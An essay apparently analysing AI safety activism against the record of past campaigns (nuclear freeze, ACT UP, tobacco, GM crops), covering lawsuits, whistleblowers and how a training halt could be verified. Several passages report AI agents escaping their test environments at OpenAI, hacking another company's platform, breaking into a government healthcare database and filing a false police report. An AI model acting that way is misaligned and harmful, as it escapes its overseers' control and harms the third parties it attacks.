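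The Christian magazine Sojourners makes the movement's usual argument that the nuclear freeze was too popular for the White House to ignore, so Reagan toned down his language and began to support arms control. Internal White House memos from 1982 support the first part of this argument. Anyone who calls the campaign a failure has to explain why Reagan's staff worked so hard to answer it.

Krauthammer's remark is about whether a freeze was good policy. A campaign can use effective methods to promote a poor proposal, so an AI activist could copy Forsberg's organising without defending her plan. But if AI activists use the word "freeze", opponents can revive the old argument and attack them by attacking the 1980s campaign.

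Supporters of the freeze are selective too. Irreplaceable tells its followers that after the 1982 march "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". It leaves out that the House approved money for the MX missile less than a year later, and that the treaty that removed some missiles did not come until 1987, after Gorbachev had taken power. Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the arms race* (2026) praises the movement but acknowledges that the danger has returned. The Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents catastrophe, stood at four minutes to midnight in 1981 and stands at 85 seconds in 2026.

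## Where the comparison with AI fails and where it holds

ACT UP formed in early 1987, and by July 1988 the FDA was letting patients import unapproved AIDS drugs. Few campaigns have produced results so quickly. Friends of the Earth campaigned for three years to get Britain's climate law, and 34 years passed between the Surgeon General's report on smoking and the 1998 tobacco settlement.

AI safety advocates may have less time than any of these past movements had. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. A campaign that started in December 2026 and moved as fast as ACT UP would win its first concession in spring 2028.

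The forecast could be wrong, and such a system would not necessarily cause a catastrophe as soon as it appeared. Campaigners also have a head start, having held their first protests about catastrophic risk in 2023. But if the forecast is even roughly right, some methods are too slow. Californians will not vote on statewide ballot measures at a general election again until November 2028. The American climate subsidies of 2022 had less than three years to gain defenders, which was not enough. A court order or a company's decision can take effect much sooner. Planning only for 2027 is also risky, because opponents will bring up the prediction if nothing dramatic happens that year.

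### Victims and disasters

People with AIDS could describe how slow drug approval was harming them, and the states that sued tobacco companies could add up their hospital bills. Human extinction from AI has not happened, so nobody can give comparable evidence of its harm.

Today's chatbots have alleged victims. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that ChatGPT gave information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm. In October eight more states sued, alleging that it had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Cases like these could easily end in age checks and warning labels, which would do nothing about the loss of control that AI safety advocates fear. But the eight states are also using these alleged harms to seek protection from one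 that hasn't happened yet. They want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

Charlie Harrison, the researcher who estimated the effects of technology protests, distinguishes two kinds of shocking event in *Go Mobilize*. A warning shot causes serious harm or shows that it is possible. A trigger event brings people into a movement, whether or not it reveals any real danger. The Three Mile Island accident was both. When Harrison wrote in 2023, AI protesters had not benefited from a trigger event.

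AI has since had something close to a warning shot. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's online platform, and OpenAI did not notice for days. The complaint also describes an agent that got into an Australian government healthcare database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

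Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout, launched the month after the OpenAI escape, so the incident may have helped it. But the walkout drew few people to OpenAI's office, and no AI incident has frightened the public the way Three Mile Island did.

### No hearing to attend

An American company needs no permit to train a model, so AI has no equivalent of the hearings at which opponents challenged nuclear reactors. Data centres do need local approval and large amounts of electricity, and residents can delay them much as they delayed reactors. But the delay costs an AI company less than it cost a utility, which could earn nothing from a half-finished reactor, because the AI company can rent computing power elsewhere and keep training.

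Congress attached reactor hearings to an accident insurance bill that the nuclear industry wanted, which suggests one way to get hearings for AI. AI companies may one day want similar help. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the companies ask Congress to limit their liability, advocates could ask for public hearings in return.

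### A rival who must also stop

A smoking ban in Berkeley protected people there whatever other cities did, but a halt to advanced AI in one country would protect its people only until another country built it. The nuclear freeze campaign faced the same problem and responded by asking both superpowers to stop together.

Verifying a halt on AI would be harder than verifying a halt on missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and seismometers can detect underground nuclear tests. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but a photograph can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions from users of an old one. Inspectors would need access to records of what the chips had computed, or monitoring equipment that the owner could not tamper with.

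Cheating could also matter more under an AI agreement than under nuclear arms control, because a single secret training run might produce the system the agreement was meant to prevent. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance much when each side had thousands of warheads.

Chips are easier to count than training runs, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. *Go Mobilize* names Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC among the key suppliers, and argues that American control over hardware would let the United States impose a temporary halt without a treaty. Inspectors could check a halt on new chips at the factories, but it would not affect chips that companies already own. Better methods also let developers get more from the same hardware.

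American and Soviet scientists used seismic stations in Kazakhstan to show that monitoring could work before their governments agreed to a test ban. AI researchers could likewise test ways to inspect data centres now, so that a lack of proven methods does not delay a treaty.

The companies are also rivals, and American law makes it risky for them to slow down together. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies under antitrust law, arguing that a joint slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow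 down by itself.

Cage-free campaigners could approach one company at a time, because a restaurant chain that bought better eggs lost little to its competitors. An AI company that pauses alone could lose its place at the front of the industry. Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies or at least made such talks possible. Lobbyists could therefore ask for a legal exemption for safety agreements, a narrow request that some of the companies would support.

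### Users, money and politicians

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them would object to losing it. Smoking was also very common when the campaign against it began. Campaigners restricted where people could smoke and raised the price of cigarettes, but mostly did not try to take cigarettes away from smokers. A halt on training more capable models would likewise let people keep using the models they already have, and they would miss only improvements they had not yet seen. Investors counting on those improvements would have much more to lose.

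In 2023 Harrison thought that the AI industry was probably lobbying no harder than biotechnology companies had in the late 1990s. Those companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. This comparison is out of date, because Leading the Future, the pro-industry political network, launched with more than $100 million. Heavy spending doesn't guarantee success, however, as the tobacco industry's expensive defeats in California showed.

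The president's position may matter more, as it did in the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves but has said he is open to more guardrails. Democrats, who want to regulate AI, won back control of Congress in November. Harrison considered the lack of political allies the main obstacle for AI protests in 2023. That obstacle is now smaller, though few of these politicians have endorsed anything as drastic as a pause.

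### Europe's genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are the best test of whether campaigners can hold back a profitable technology that hasn't caused a disaster. Scientists altered the crops' genes in the laboratory, for example to help them survive weedkiller. Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. The technology had caused no public health disaster, and most early experts were optimistic about it.

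Activists had criticised genetic engineering for years without much public interest. In March 1996 the first GM crops reached Europe, just as an outbreak of mad cow disease in Britain was damaging trust in food safety. The following February, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep named Dolly. Neither the disease nor the sheep had anything to do with GM food, but newspapers paid it far more attention, and opposition rose quickly. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, gives survey figures that include these:

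| Country | Opposed to GM food, 1996 | Opposed, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Britain | 33% | 53% |
| Germany | 44% | 51% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% |

Friends of the Earth pressured supermarkets through leaflets and the media. Iceland, a British chain, dropped GM ingredients from its own-brand food in March 1998, and by the spring of 1999 almost every large European chain had done the same. European supermarkets were few and powerful, but they competed fiercely on the quality of their food and could easily buy unmodified ingredients. The seed companies depended on the supermarkets far more than the reverse, so the pressure moved up the supply chain until farmers outside Europe avoided crops they might not be able to sell. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, the sociologist Schurman (2004) treats this kind of industry structure as a primary reason for the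 movement's success.

Campaigners also worked with governments. European law had required special approval for GM products since 1990, and each member state could object or ask for more evidence. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were already cautious, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth helped officials in those countries find scientific papers and experts who considered particular crops risky. Requests for information brought the approval system to a standstill in 1998, and in June 1999 five countries refused to approve anything new. Green parties were in the French and German governments by then. The campaign therefore combined insider and outsider tactics without huge crowds. Harrison found no GM protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people.

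Some activists destroyed crops in trial fields, which forced researchers to pay for security. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The destruction probably contributed, but companies also had less reason to test crops that supermarkets would not buy and governments would not approve.

By 2018 Europe was growing less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, while the United States was growing more than 70 million. The resistance has since weakened. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted new rules for plants made with newer gene-editing methods. Plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding will be treated much like ordinary crops (*European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*, 2026). Member states may still ban the cultivation of other gene-edited plants (ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for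 Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*). Campaigners call the change deregulation by the back door (AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules*, 2026). Even so, the campaigners had kept a lucrative technology almost entirely off European farms for more than 25 years.

AI has no equivalent of the supermarkets in the campaign, which could reject the product on everyone's behalf and easily buy a substitute. *Go Mobilize* adds that boycotts are unlikely to stop AI development because AI has so many uses, many models are free, and developers were accepting large losses to build them. European governments also have less freedom to act alone on AI, since the AI Act sets common rules for advanced models.

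The campaign against GM crops also succeeded only in Europe. The area planted with them worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 40 million in 1999 and 185 million in 2016. Europeans who wanted to keep GM crops out of their own fields and shops could still count this as a victory. But a European halt on AI would not protect Europe from a dangerous system trained in California.

The American part of the history of GM crops is more relevant to AI because most of the leading AI developers are American. The United States never had a moratorium. Regulators there judged each crop mainly by the safety of the final product, and retailers had less power over the rest of the supply chain. Activists still helped get GM potatoes and a type of GM wheat shelved. In the potatoes' case, restaurant chains told farmers that they feared campaigns against their French fries.

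Most scientists also think GM food is safe. If they are right, the European campaign against it succeeded without a disaster or a real danger. Its success is therefore evidence that the campaigners were powerful, but not that they judged the risk correctly.

### Whether AI is more like the railways

In a comment on Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Mikhail objects that AI is "more like railroads" than like GM crops. He argues that no opponent the activists faced in Harrison's cases was willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers did not see those technologies as uniquely important to a country's competitiveness. He thinks AI could become more like CFCs, which governments restricted because they damage the ozone layer, but only if scientists clearly agree that AI threatens human existence.

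Harrison replies that an industry may not spend as much as it could, and that actual lobbying on AI was no greater than on GM crops or climate change. He points out that nuclear weapons mattered a great deal to national security, yet Sweden gave up its programme and Reagan pursued arms control. He accepts that AI may be more strategically important than his other examples, and says he doesn't know enough about railways to judge that comparison.

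Mikhail has the better argument about competitiveness. A country without GM crops paid slightly more for food, while a country without railways would have had a weaker economy and a slower army. Most governments now see AI as more like railways, and Trump opposes broad regulation partly because he fears falling behind China. The nuclear weapons examples don't fully counter this argument, because Sweden was a small country that could rely on others' restraint, and the superpowers reduced their arsenals without giving them up. But the railway comparison also suggests that partial success is possible. Opponents of railways in the nineteenth century often got routes moved and safety rules passed, even though they couldn't stop railways from being built.

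### Warnings from the people in charge

Opponents of the tobacco industry needed leaked files to show what its executives knew, whereas the leaders of AI companies have publicly warned of the danger themselves. In November 2026, their opponents took those statements to court.

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei, who put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. The complaint relies on California's law against unfair competition, which covers unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call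 unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from independently directing research into such systems. No court had ruled on the case by 13 November.

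AI executives' warnings make it hard for their companies to deny that the risk exists. But the warnings could also help the companies, because much of the case against the tobacco companies was about deception, and AI companies can say that they warned everyone.

The nonprofits have a good answer, which is that someone who never uses a chatbot would also die in an AI catastrophe. In that respect AI is more like secondhand smoke than smoking, because many people would bear the risk without having chosen it.

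Past lawsuits give little reason to expect a halt. The tobacco suits won money, documents and limits on marketing, but no court stopped the companies from making cigarettes. The Calvert Cliffs ruling forced the government to study the environmental effects of reactors, but the plant opened anyway. That case also relied on a specific duty Congress had given federal agencies, while California's unfair competition law does not mention AI. If the suit lasts long enough, it may do more good by forcing the AI companies to hand over internal documents, as Minnesota's suit did with the tobacco companies.

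Florida's case shows how a lawsuit might matter before any ruling. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that an OpenAI spokesperson then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed, but the July escape also gave OpenAI reason to pause.

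### Researchers who leave and researchers who stay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. He considered the two companies' safety work inadequate under the competitive pressure they face, but did not call it fake.

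Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The tobacco whistleblowers Merrell Williams and Jeffrey Wigand revealed evidence that the tobacco companies had hidden, whereas Coxon's resignation mainly gave more force to a warning that leaders of AI companies had already made. A future AI whistleblower could reveal more, such as a failed safety test that the company had not reported.

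AI safety advocates depend heavily on experts who work for the companies they warn about. These experts understand the systems best, but they have salaries, shares and colleagues to consider. Critics can dismiss an employee's warning as marketing and a former employee's warning as a grudge. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientists had similar conflicts of interest. The core-cooling hearings helped by letting outsiders question them in public, but AI researchers have no comparable forum.

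Employees can also put pressure on their company from inside. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examines their successes up to 2019. In March 2018 news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a US military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. That year 50 researchers also boycotted a South Korean university over its links with an arms company, and the university soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons.

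Belfield attributes much of AI specialists' power to their scarcity. Companies were competing for a small number of them and could not easily replace those who left. Even Demis Hassabis of DeepMind advised researchers to "vote with their feet". ACT UP had a similar advantage, because medical researchers could not run drug trials without patients.

This bargaining power may not last. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, a threat to resign will put much less pressure on the company. Project Maven was also one contract among many, while a halt to training would threaten a company's whole business. In July 2026 senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement in which they acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. This suggests that they did not expect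 to change their employers' course by themselves.

Protest from outside a company can strengthen or weaken employees inside it. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that the movement against biotechnology weakened the technology's supporters inside the companies and made investment in it look riskier. Some companies then moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany. AI protesters have more potential allies inside the companies than GM protesters had at Monsanto, the largest seed company they opposed. Harrison warns that disruptive tactics could drive those allies away.

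### Few companies to persuade

The November lawsuit names only five developers, and they depend on a few chip suppliers. This concentration gives AI safety campaigners an advantage over climate campaigners, who face emissions from millions of businesses and billions of people. Tobacco was similarly concentrated, and the 1998 settlement could begin with four companies.

Companies in a small industry can also organise easily, and each has more to lose. Chipmakers are harder to pressure than European supermarkets because they sell to AI developers, not worried shoppers. A government could still use them to control access to chips, as American officials already do when they restrict exports to China. The concentration therefore helps insiders who want an enforceable rule more than outsiders who want to organise a boycott.

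### When a partial win counts

The movements against smoking and caged hens could do a great deal of good even if they failed to reach their main goal. Every person who gives up smoking is likely to live longer, even if everyone else continues, and a hen that leaves a cage is better off even while millions of others remain in theirs.

Partial success may achieve less in preventing an AI catastrophe than it did in many past movements. If four of five developers stop and the fifth builds an uncontrollable system, everyone may still suffer the catastrophe. A six-month delay achieves little if developers use it to buy chips and then train a larger model than they would have dared to before.

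A partial measure can still lower the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range, and a rule on testing would prevent one in five of the possible catastrophes. The rule would cut the risk to 8%, which, with about 8 billion people alive, is equivalent to saving 160 million lives on average. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that a rule does not have to remove the danger to be worth a campaign. A delay can also lower the risk if researchers use it to find better ways to control AI, or if governments use it to negotiate.

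This reply is sound, but it makes the details of each measure matter more. A weak smoking ban usually did at least a little good, whereas a weak AI rule could increase the risk if it slowed only the most careful companies or persuaded the public that officials had solved the problem. The 1963 test ban, for example, dealt with fallout but did not slow nuclear testing. Campaigners would also find it hard to learn from their results, because people would notice no difference if the risk fell from 10% to 8%.

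### Conditions at the end of 2026

| Mechanism | What it needed in the past | Whether AI has it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing challenges | A permit that outsiders could contest, and delays that cost the owner money | No for training models; partly for building data centres |
| A mutual freeze | A rival willing to stop, and a way to check | Some company leaders favour a joint slowdown; no treaty or proven way to inspect training |
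| Seats with the regulator | Officials or researchers who needed the protesters' cooperation | Companies need their staff, but not the protesters outside |
| Local and state rules | Governments that could act alone, and no preemption | Yes in American states, though companies can move and Congress could override them |
| Lawsuits over past harm | Identifiable victims and internal documents | Nine states have sued OpenAI over harm to users |
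| A lawsuit to stop development | A specific legal duty that a court could enforce | Doubtful; the November suit relies on a general law |
| Company pledges | A change that costs less than bad publicity | Yes for early testing by outsiders; no for a pause |
| Rejection by buyers | A few powerful buyers with an easy substitute | No |
| Whistleblowers | Secrets that contradict what companies say in public | Partly; leaders already admit the main risk |
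| Pressure from staff | Workers whom companies cannot easily replace | Yes, but perhaps not for long |
| Allies in government | Divided leaders, or a party that takes up the cause | Partly; Congress is changing hands, but the president prefers self-policing |
| A deal with the industry | Few companies, a serious threat and an agreed demand | Few companies, several lawsuits and no agreed demand |
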